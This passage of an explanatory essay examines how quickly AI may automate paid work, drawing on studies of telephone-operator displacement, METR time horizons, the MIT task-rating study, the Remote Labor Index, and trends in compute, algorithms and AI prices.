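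Restrepo reports results from a model of this kind, in which displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks and so spread about half of the loss across the workforce. With this effect and productivity gains included, automation accounts for 48 percent of the observed wage changes, down from 70 percent in the simple comparison. It also accounts for about 80 percent of the real wage declines. Yet it raised the average wage by 6 percent over the whole period. That estimate assumes that automating a task cut its cost by 30 percent, so the gain would be smaller if machines saved less.

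These losses were serious but slow. Restrepo estimates that workers without a college education lost 25 percent of their tasks, ten percentage points more than the average worker. A ten-point difference is associated with a relative wage loss of 17 percent in his lecture and about 12 percent in the later estimates. Spread over 36 years, that is between 0.3 and 0.5 percent a year, which would be hard to notice in any single year and is far slower than a fall of a fifth within five years.

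### Jobs that disappeared quickly

Telephone operators lost their work much more abruptly. In 1920 they made up about 2 percent of working women in the United States. They connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, until mechanical switches let callers dial for themselves. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, spent two or three years preparing an exchange, but the changeover itself took only a few minutes.

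In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) study 2,846 American cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 switched to dial telephones by 1940. Smaller cities usually switched all at once. The number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after a city switched. Some operators kept their jobs because they were still needed for long-distance calls, information and emergency services.

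To find out what happened to the others, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace women between censuses, even if they had married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, the operators in cities that switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older women were especially likely to have left the workforce. Up to 40 percent of operators quit each year anyway, and the measured effects would probably have been larger if fewer young women had done so.

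Younger women who entered the labour market after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier generations had been. Many became secretaries or typists, though some took lower-paid restaurant work. Wage data are limited, but Feigenbaum and Gross find no evidence that local pay settled at a significantly lower level. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for the available workers. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

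Each town switched from manual to dial telephone service suddenly, but the change was gradual across the country. Dial service reached 32 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Assuming the share was close to zero in 1920, about 4 percent of the remaining manual telephones switched each year in the 1920s. About 5 percent switched each year in the 1930s, and the last ones switched in 1978. Women who lost their jobs as operators in one town were therefore not competing for work with every other operator in the country at once.

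Mechanical switches had existed since the 1890s, so the delay was not mainly due to a missing invention. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that AT&T had built almost all of its business around its operators, so it had to adapt many other activities before it could replace them. Even then, mechanical switching was profitable only in larger markets until the technology improved or the local network grew. It may therefore take decades for a machine that can do a task to take over most of the work.

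Power looms spread through Britain over several decades in the early nineteenth century, and many hand-loom weavers kept working at home for lower and lower pay. Unlike the operators, whose jobs disappeared while pay elsewhere held up, the weavers' pay fell before their occupation shrank. Anyone tracking only employment would have noticed their decline late. Economists Freund and Mann mention weavers to make the more general point that automation usually changes the tasks within a job long before it eliminates the job.

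Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived such a change. Cash machines took over one of their most common tasks, but American banks kept employing large numbers of tellers for decades. Each branch needed fewer of them, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more. Tellers also spent more of their time advising customers and selling other services. Mechanical switches, by contrast, replaced almost everything that local operators did.

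How suddenly workers lose out depends heavily on how much of their job a machine takes over at once and on whether they can find other work that pays as well. When a town automated its telephone exchange, a young woman who had not yet become an operator could learn to type instead, but an experienced operator had spent years on a skill the town no longer needed.

Average wages depend more on how many people lose their work at the same time. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that telephone automation affected a small share of employment compared with what robots, software or AI might affect. With everyone else's pay unchanged, average pay would fall by a fifth only if a fifth of workers, earning average wages, lost their jobs and found no others. For that to happen within five years, 4 percent of the workforce would have to lose their jobs each year. Telephone operators were only 2 percent of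 working women, and AT&T took twenty years to convert 60 percent of its telephones.

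## How fast AI is improving at paid tasks

AT&T replaced its operators town by town, partly because it had to prepare each exchange in advance. A new AI model can reach customers everywhere on the day of its release. If each new model could do a whole class of work that the previous one always got wrong, many people could lose their work at the same time. Workers and governments would have more warning if each model were only slightly better at everything than the last.

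Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call the sudden pattern "crashing waves" and the gradual one a "rising tide". Their study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, from the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), finds a rising tide. METR's time horizons, probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially, look more like crashing waves.

### METR's time horizons

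METR fits a curve to each model's results on software and research tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, to relate its success rate to task duration. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task duration at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
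| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. Anthropic gave the figure for Opus 4.6 in *When AI builds itself*, and METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026.

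According to the January update, the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. It has therefore grown faster than a single exponential. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and doubling every 89 days by 17. METR changed its method in March 2026, which lowered the measured horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, so 89 days may be slightly too short.

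It is hard to tell whether this pace has continued, because the best models now succeed at almost all of METR's tasks. With so few failures, there is little data for estimating the task length at which a model would succeed 50 percent of the time. METR has also measured human times for only a handful of tasks longer than eight hours, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. The test would barely distinguish a model with a time horizon of 20 hours from one with a time horizon of 200 hours if both passed nearly every task.

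Time horizons also vary widely by type of work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A five-hour horizon could shrink to three minutes. These horizons have grown at about the same rate as the main series, which Epoch AI estimates doubles roughly twice a year. At that rate, computer use is about three years behind software.

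### What experienced workers think of AI's answers

Mertens and colleagues tested a much broader range of work. From the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the database that Scholl and Hanson used, they used GPT-4 to identify 11,768 for which a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. The excluded tasks were mainly physical. They then used GPT-5 to write realistic examples of the remaining tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to answer it.

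The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers recruited Americans with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation. Each participant judged five models' answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the work would take a person.

They rated each answer from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager would accept it without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The July 2026 version of the study uses 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. Across all models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9.

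The leading models improved quickly. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, they gave acceptable answers about 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

Success rates ranged from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. The study includes only the parts of a repairer's job that involve text, such as writing up a fault, and these may be easier than a lawyer's written work. The higher rate for repair therefore does not mean that AI is better at physical repairs than at law.

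Longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. Across all models, a tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. In more than half of the 22 job families, from healthcare to farming, the effect was weaker than that or too small to distinguish from chance.

### Steep and flat curves

Mertens and colleagues disagree with METR about the slope of the success-duration curve. The slope measures how much the natural logarithm of the odds of success changes when a task gets ten times as long. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 60 percent means odds of 1.5. Mertens and colleagues find a slope of −0.27 in their own data and −1.08 when they re-estimate the curve from METR's data.

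| Length compared with a task AI does half the time | Success rate, slope −1.08 | Success rate, slope −0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth | 90% | 63% |
| A tenth | 75% | 57% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times | 25% | 43% |
| A hundred times | 10% | 37% |

(Calculated from the two slopes.)

On the steep curve, AI usually succeeds at short tasks and usually fails at long ones. A better model moves the whole curve towards longer tasks, and the success rate rises most for tasks near the middle. People who do those tasks see AI go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, while people who do much longer tasks notice little change. On the flat curve, success rates are similar for short and long tasks, and they rise together. The change is not sudden for any group of workers, but people who work with text can't protect themselves for long by moving to longer tasks.

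How quickly AI masters a particular task depends on the slope and on how fast the curve moves.

| | METR's tasks | MIT's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −1.08 | −0.31 |
| Time for the task length at a given success rate to double | 4.3 months | 2.7 months |
| Growth in that length in a year | 7 times | 22 times |
| One-year gain on a task AI now does half the time | 21 points | 10 points |
| Time for a task to go from 10 to 90 percent success | 5 years | 11 years |

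(Partly calculated. METR's column uses its doubling time since 2023, and MIT's slope here is for leading models only.)

By doubling time, AI is improving faster at MIT's tasks than at METR's. By success rate, it is improving about half as fast. The equation that Mertens and colleagues fit to the leading models shows how both can be true:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.438 + 0.411 × R − 0.308 × log₁₀(T)

Here p is the chance of success, R is the model's release date in years since the start of 2023, and T is the length of the task in minutes. For a model released in the spring of 2024, when R is about 1.4, and a 90-minute task, the right-hand side is about 0.41, which means a 60 percent chance of success. For a model released a year later, it is 0.82 and the chance of success is 69 percent, a gain of about nine percentage points.

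But success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a nine-point gain also makes up for a large increase in length. Over the same year, the length of task that AI completes 60 percent of the time grew about 22-fold, from an hour and a half to 32 hours, or most of a working week. An employer with 90-minute tasks would notice only that AI now succeeds about seven times in ten instead of six.

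Mertens and colleagues point out that an almost flat curve could have an extremely short doubling time even if AI had hardly improved. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which seems right for anyone interested in jobs. A short doubling time alone is weak evidence that AI is about to take over a lot of work.

Even on METR's curve, AI would take about five years to go from 10 to 90 percent success on a given task, which is less abrupt than "crashing waves" suggests. With the faster doubling time of 89 days, it would take a little over three years. However, a curve fitted to many models at once can be flatter than the curve for any one of them. If the true slope were twice as steep, these times would halve.

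### Why the slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues consider several explanations for the difference. METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, but the slope is still −0.99 without the shortest ones. Participants may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the MIT curve, but their estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

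The researchers think the kind of work may be a more important reason. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with fairly definite solutions, while theirs cover many fields and often have no single right answer. In their theoretical model, which is only one possible account, the curve gets steeper when longer tasks contain more dependent steps. If AI gets each step right 99 percent of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it succeeds at 90 percent of ten-step tasks but only 37 percent of hundred-step tasks. Mistakes matter less in a long report, where one weak paragraph does not spoil the others.

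The subject of the work plausibly explains some of the difference, but not all of it, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs in the MIT study is −0.29, nearly as flat as the average. The format of the test may matter too. The models could write no more than 700 words, and each example included all the necessary information. A task might take a person twenty hours mainly because she has to find documents, question colleagues and try things that fail. If the example supplies what she would have found, the model has to do only the last and shortest part of the work.

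### The projection to 2030

Mertens and colleagues expect that, if progress continues at the same pace, AI will give acceptable answers to 88 to 97 percent of text-based tasks by 2030, depending on the length of the task. The range is 85 to 96 percent for answers as good as an average worker's and 78 to 91 percent for better ones. By 2035, AI might match an average worker on nearly all of these tasks.

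The path to those figures follows a logistic curve, with the failure rate halving fairly steadily, every 2.2 to 2.8 years over the study period. Even a failure rate of a few percent could matter a great deal for pay, because if AI gets one answer in fifteen wrong and nobody knows which, someone still has to check all fifteen.

Mertens and colleagues regard their projection as an upper bound, because AI companies may be unable to keep increasing compute as they have, and progress in chips and algorithms may slow. But "upper bound" seems too strong, because AI could also speed up its own development. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times. Still, a faster pace would raise the projected success rate only modestly. By the equation above, a typical task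 of 2.75 hours has a 93 percent chance of success at the start of 2030. If progress doubled in speed from 2027, the chance would be 98 percent, though the failure rate would fall by more than two thirds, from 7 percent to 2.

The projection covers only tasks that a person can describe in a short prompt and AI can complete in text. Mertens and colleagues stress that they measure what AI can do, and that firms may struggle to supply the right information or may not find AI worth the cost. The 88 to 97 percent range is therefore not a forecast of the share of tasks that machines will do in 2030.

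### Complete freelance projects

AI does much worse when it has to deliver a finished product. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, created the Remote Labor Index to test this. It contains 240 projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and sound effects. AI receives the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client asked for.

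Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. Half of the projects took the freelancer at least 11.5 hours, and the average was 29 hours. The typical price was $200. Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The index leaves out physical work, projects that need conversations with the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge.

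In October 2025, the best AI agent completed six out of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Leading models of about the same age gave acceptable answers to roughly 70 percent of the MIT study's 90-minute tasks. One reason for the gap may be that a project has many parts and the client needs all of them. Suppose a project has ten parts, AI gets each one right 70 percent of the time, and the client rejects the whole project if any part is bad. AI would then complete just under 3 percent of projects. If it got each part right 90 percent of the time, it would complete 35 percent of projects, and at 95 percent it would complete 60 percent.

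Real projects do not divide so neatly, and an AI that fails at one part is more likely to fail at others. But the multiplication is the same as in Gans and Goldfarb's model of jobs, and it means that steady improvement at small tasks could look like a sudden jump to people who sell finished projects.

By July 2026, the best completion rate had risen to about 16 percent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Scale Labs' leaderboard give 15.8 percent. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), attributes the higher figure to a test that American export controls had interrupted after 218 projects, and 35 successes out of 218 would be 16.1 percent. The lower figure fits 38 successes out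 of all 240 projects, so it is very probably the score for the completed test and the better one to use.

Part of the rise may come from changes in the test. At launch, an AI agent could spend up to $30 on each project. The July agents could spend $50, or $150 in Fable 5's case, and could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs. The testers also added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The leaderboard lists no model under both the old and new setups, so it can't show how much of the gain came from better models. However, someone who wanted to replace a freelancer could use the new setup too, so the higher score still reflects a real improvement in what AI agents can do.

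Most of the work was still poor in July. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. An AI judge can miss such flaws. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with an AI, GPT-5.5's measured completion rate was 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent under human review. A client who can't do the work herself may also miss the flaws.

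The index also supports one of the MIT study's findings, since projects that took a freelancer longer were no harder for AI. If anything, AI did slightly better on them. It struggles with some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The index's projects come with the client's real files and can require large, complicated results, so the MIT study's short prompts and answers cannot be the only reason for its flat curve. Outside software, the time a task takes a person appears to be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. This weakens any forecast that uses task length to estimate when the rest of the economy will automate, including the very rapid ones that Tadepalli's figures would imply.

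### Extending the trend

Almost any curve can fit two scores. The scores here are 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 15.8 percent in July 2026, which this section treats as eight months apart.

If growth is exponential, the completion rate rises by a factor of 6.3 every eight months, doubling every three, and reaches 50 percent about five months after July. If growth is linear, the rate rises by 1.66 percentage points a month and reaches 50 percent after 21 months. If growth follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the odds of success rise from 0.026 to 0.188 in eight months, a factor of 7.3, and reach 1, a 50 percent success rate, about seven months later.

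A later score lets us check these predictions. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the leaderboard on 10 November 2026, about four months after the July results, with 41.3 percent.

| Assumed growth | Months from July to reach 50 percent | Predicted best score in November |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5 | 40% |
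| Logistic | 7 | 34% |
| Linear | 21 | 22% |
| Actual best score | – | 41.3% |

(Predictions calculated from the October 2025 and July 2026 scores.)

The exponential prediction matched the results almost exactly, while the linear one was far off. Anyone who had dismissed the early scores as negligible would have been proved wrong within a year, much as Drum's chessboard image suggests.

However, the result depends on a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra was third with 20.8. Without Fable 5.2, the linear prediction of 22 percent would have been close and the exponential one far too high. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, one day before the leaderboard, so the better prediction switched from the linear to the exponential almost overnight. Progress on this test comes in jumps that are not visible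 in a curve drawn through the best scores.

The early part of the trend is also uncertain because so few projects had been completed. If the best agent had completed nine projects at launch instead of six, the predicted date for reaching 50 percent on an exponential trend would have been more than six months after July, rather than five months after.

The Center for AI Safety describes the score as doubling every three months and suggests that AI may soon be able to do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The Dutch report notes that this is a prediction, not a measurement. An exponential curve fitted to the whole record, from October 2025 to November 2026, reaches 90 percent after about three and a half more months, a logistic curve after about ten, and a straight line after about sixteen. All three reach 50 percent within three months, so reaching that score will do little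 to show which curve is right.

A 90 percent completion rate would also leave much remote work untouched. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and each one starts after someone has decided what to commission and written a brief.

### From test tasks to whole jobs

GDPval, the OpenAI test from which Tadepalli took his task lengths, compares AI's work with that of professionals. Epoch AI estimates that it cost millions of dollars to build, since its 1,320 tasks took experts an average of seven hours each. GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026, soon after OpenAI published the test, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better still.

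GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5 percent of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, although it performed as well as professionals on GDPval. GDPval's tasks are shorter and tidier, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, a harder internal version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the previous Astra model. The article gives no overall score, so the rise could be from 20 to 26 percent or from 90 to 96, which would have very different implications for professionals in those fields.

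Epoch AI argues that all such tests share a basic flaw. Researchers want to run them often and score them quickly, so they choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite end, while real work is messier. If parity on GDPval had meant that AI could do the occupations the test covers, the economic effects should have been obvious by early 2026, but Epoch AI saw only muted ones. The criticism is reasonable, but firms take time to adopt new technology, so muted effects do not prove that the test overstated what AI could do.

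Epoch AI suggests that people test AI on tasks from their own jobs and judge whether they would use the results. One of its researchers tried this with three tasks and estimated when AI would succeed at them.

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for the GATE economic model | The site worked, but gave wrong figures and lacked some features | 10% | Late 2027 |
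| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many errors that rewriting it was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Copied the main text to one site, but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The researcher found moving the article the most tedious of these tasks, but AI was worst at it. The agent's cursor once hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Workers save little time if they have to watch the agent for such mistakes.

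Reliability is still a problem for newer models. According to OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports on all five attempts, so it got more than a third wrong at least once.

Three tasks judged by one person are not much evidence. The researcher spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each and acknowledges that more experienced users might get better results. But a later test at the same organisation was no more favourable to AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2, which had completed 41 percent of the freelance projects.

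Even if AI succeeded at all three tasks, that would not mean it could do the researcher's job. Epoch AI expects that other parts of the job would then become the bottleneck. For example, its staff write questions before podcast interviews. If AI became better at that, the hard part would be understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions. People struggle to foresee such bottlenecks, so they tend to predict that a job will disappear as soon as AI can do its most visible task.

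The researcher expects this to continue for some years after 2029 before AI can do the whole job. The change would be gradual for someone who can keep moving to the next bottleneck. A freelancer who sells one kind of finished product has fewer options, because the client may have no other work to offer once AI can make that product.

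## What capability gains cost in compute and money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) attributes recent AI progress mainly to scale. It estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If AI companies can't sustain that growth, progress will probably slow. Cost also matters once a model exists, because a firm will hand a task to AI only if that is cheaper than having a person do it.

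### Why steady gains need exponential compute

A *scaling law* relates a model's error to the compute that went into training it. In its simplest form,

error = B × C^(−α)

where C is compute, B is a constant and α determines how quickly the error falls. Error here means how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers at OpenAI reported an α of about 0.05 in 2020. With that value, ten times as much compute cuts the error by 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11 percent. Halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. Later versions of the formula add a minimum error that no amount of compute can remove.

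AI progress is logarithmic in the sense that each equal step requires companies to multiply compute again, so adding the same amount of compute each time brings smaller and smaller gains. But if compute grows fivefold a year, the error falls by a steady 8 percent a year, and the millionfold increase takes less than nine years.

Similarly, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a roughly straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If compute alone explained this rise, a tenfold increase in compute would add about 20 points.

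Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year. The table shows what would happen if the index depended only on that cost and companies stopped multiplying their budgets.

| Year | Training cost, growing 3.5-fold a year | Index | Training cost, growing by a fixed amount | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 164 | 3.5 | 164 |
| 2 | 12 | 178 | 6 | 170 |
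| 3 | 43 | 192 | 8.5 | 174 |
| 4 | 150 | 206 | 11 | 177 |

(Illustrative calculation; the starting cost is 1.)

The table exaggerates the role of money, since chips and algorithms also improve. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Training compute grew at about the same pace throughout, so something else must have contributed. The change roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for good answers.

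### What a point on the index means

The straight line is partly a result of how Epoch AI draws the scale. Its statistical method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who place models and tests on a single scale even when the models have not all taken the same tests. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, builds a similar scale with the formula

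ln(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d)

where s is a model's score on a test, θ is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. One more unit of capability raises that to 73 percent, and a second to 88 percent.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to these two. Globaia, a website that charts it, calls the scale "linear but arbitrary" and warns that old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates the index.

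Stretching the scale so that every 14 points counted as a doubling would make the same models appear to improve exponentially. Epoch AI does the reverse with METR's time horizons, taking their logarithm to turn an exponential rise into a roughly straight line. Whether progress looks linear or exponential is therefore weak evidence of how many tasks machines will take over.

Even the distances between models, which any extension of the index into the future relies on, are uncertain. Zhu removed six tests whose results suggested that newer models might have seen the questions in training. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales, but one of his estimates of how quickly AI gets cheaper at a given capability dropped from 59 to 32 percent a year. With the method he had chosen in advance, the change was smaller and could have been due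 to chance.

### How much comes from better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by an estimated factor of about 3 to 60 a year. The estimates vary largely because they measure different things.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and other colleagues. It covers 2012 to 2023 and includes only *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues finds somewhat faster progress, broadly consistent with earlier work. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, estimates a yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training.

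MIRI's estimate measures *catch-up* progress, or how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a company can train a small model to imitate a larger one's worked answers, while the company that built the larger model had nothing comparable to copy. Newer models may also have been trained on more of the test questions, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. The true rate at the frontier is therefore probably well below sixtyfold, though the old threefold figure is probably too low because it excludes everything after pre-training.

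*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient to run each year, after allowing for cheaper chips and competition. Tadepalli uses a more precise version of this figure, 3.2 times, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. That range is wide, so forecasts that depend on the exact rate deserve little confidence.

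The index rose by 14 points a year whatever the cause, so a higher estimate of the contribution from algorithms does not mean that AI has improved faster than people thought. If algorithms contributed more to that rise, compute contributed less, and a shortage of chips or money would slow progress less.

### When a feasible task is worth automating

Suppose AI attempts a task once, and a person checks the result and does the task herself if AI has failed. Using AI saves money if

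c + v < p × w

where c is the price of the attempt, v is the cost of checking, p is the chance of success and w is the cost of having a person do the task from the start.

Suppose an hour of bookkeeping costs $50. If checking the AI's work costs $10 and the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time, the firm saves money as long as the attempt costs less than $25. If checking takes half an hour and the AI succeeds half the time, the firm saves nothing even if the AI is free. Lower AI prices cannot help with a task like this until AI becomes more reliable or its work becomes easier to check.

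In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg and colleagues showed that feasible automation often costs more than it saves. They studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Of the wages American firms paid for visual tasks that such systems could do, only 23 percent went to tasks worth automating. In one example, five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their time inspecting food. Automating the inspections would save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of building and maintaining the system.

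Much of that cost came from adapting a system to each task. Today's general models can do many tasks without special training, and AI companies spread the cost of developing them over millions of customers. The bakery might now need little more than a camera, some software and a small fee for each picture. Installation and mistakes could still cost more than $14,000, but adapting the system, the largest obstacle in the 2024 study, has become much cheaper.

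The cost of running a model also looks low compared with wages. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50 percent time horizon for roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models improved. Bills have grown because the models do longer tasks. By the formula above, an AI that succeeds half the time at 3 percent of the wage saves money as long as checking costs less than 47 percent of the wage. The savings on such tasks therefore depend much more on how long people spend checking the AI's work than on the price of the AI.

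### How fast AI is getting cheaper

*The plunging price of thought*, a report by Roodman (2026) with Emberson for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026) repeats the report's most striking example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for 0.04 cents a question. That is a fall of at least 80-fold a year, much faster than the overall rate of 13-fold.

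The fall in prices seems to be slowing. *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that prices fell by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter after two years. The yearly fall therefore shrank from about 75-fold to a little under fivefold. *The price of AI is crashing*, in Tom's Hardware, points out that the figures are based on test questions. The price of a right answer in an exam may be a poor guide to the price of a finished piece of work.

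Gundlach and colleagues find a similar but slower fall in price, of five- to tenfold a year for a given test performance. But the price of running the best available models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, they find, because those models are larger and reason for longer. If running the best model on a task costs $1 this year, matching its performance might cost 10 to 20 cents next year, while running next year's best model might cost $3 to $18.

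Zhu's estimate is much lower. AI companies charge by the *token*, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. He combined 21,024 posted prices with his capability scale and found that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Existing models got only 7 percent cheaper a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the old ones. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, and the price at constant capability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

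The studies disagree less than these figures suggest. Zhu estimates the posted price of capability across the whole market, while Roodman and Gundlach track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, as well as their price. In another example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to reach 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its tokens cost almost three times as much each, but the total cost fell by about two thirds.

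The price that matters for automation is that of a completed task, and Zhu could not establish whether it rose or fell. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and his task data covered 14 of the 87 models in the Epoch AI report's record of the cheapest options. In the November revision of his paper, he withdrew an earlier result on this point. The evidence that tasks are getting cheaper is therefore fairly strong for test questions and weak for ordinary work.

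### Toby Ord's case for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent capability gains have become expensive and will stay so. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his case and replies to it. Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. Users pay for those longer answers every time, whereas a company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers.

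Ord also thinks reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute when answering raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. That is roughly half the gain, so at the same rate reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the first improvement. Ord concludes that the growth in compute behind recent progress will soon improve models much less.

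His own cost figures are less favourable than Redwood Research's. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 on two-hour tasks. A model close to the limit of its ability can therefore cost as much as a professional, even if it is very cheap on slightly easier work.

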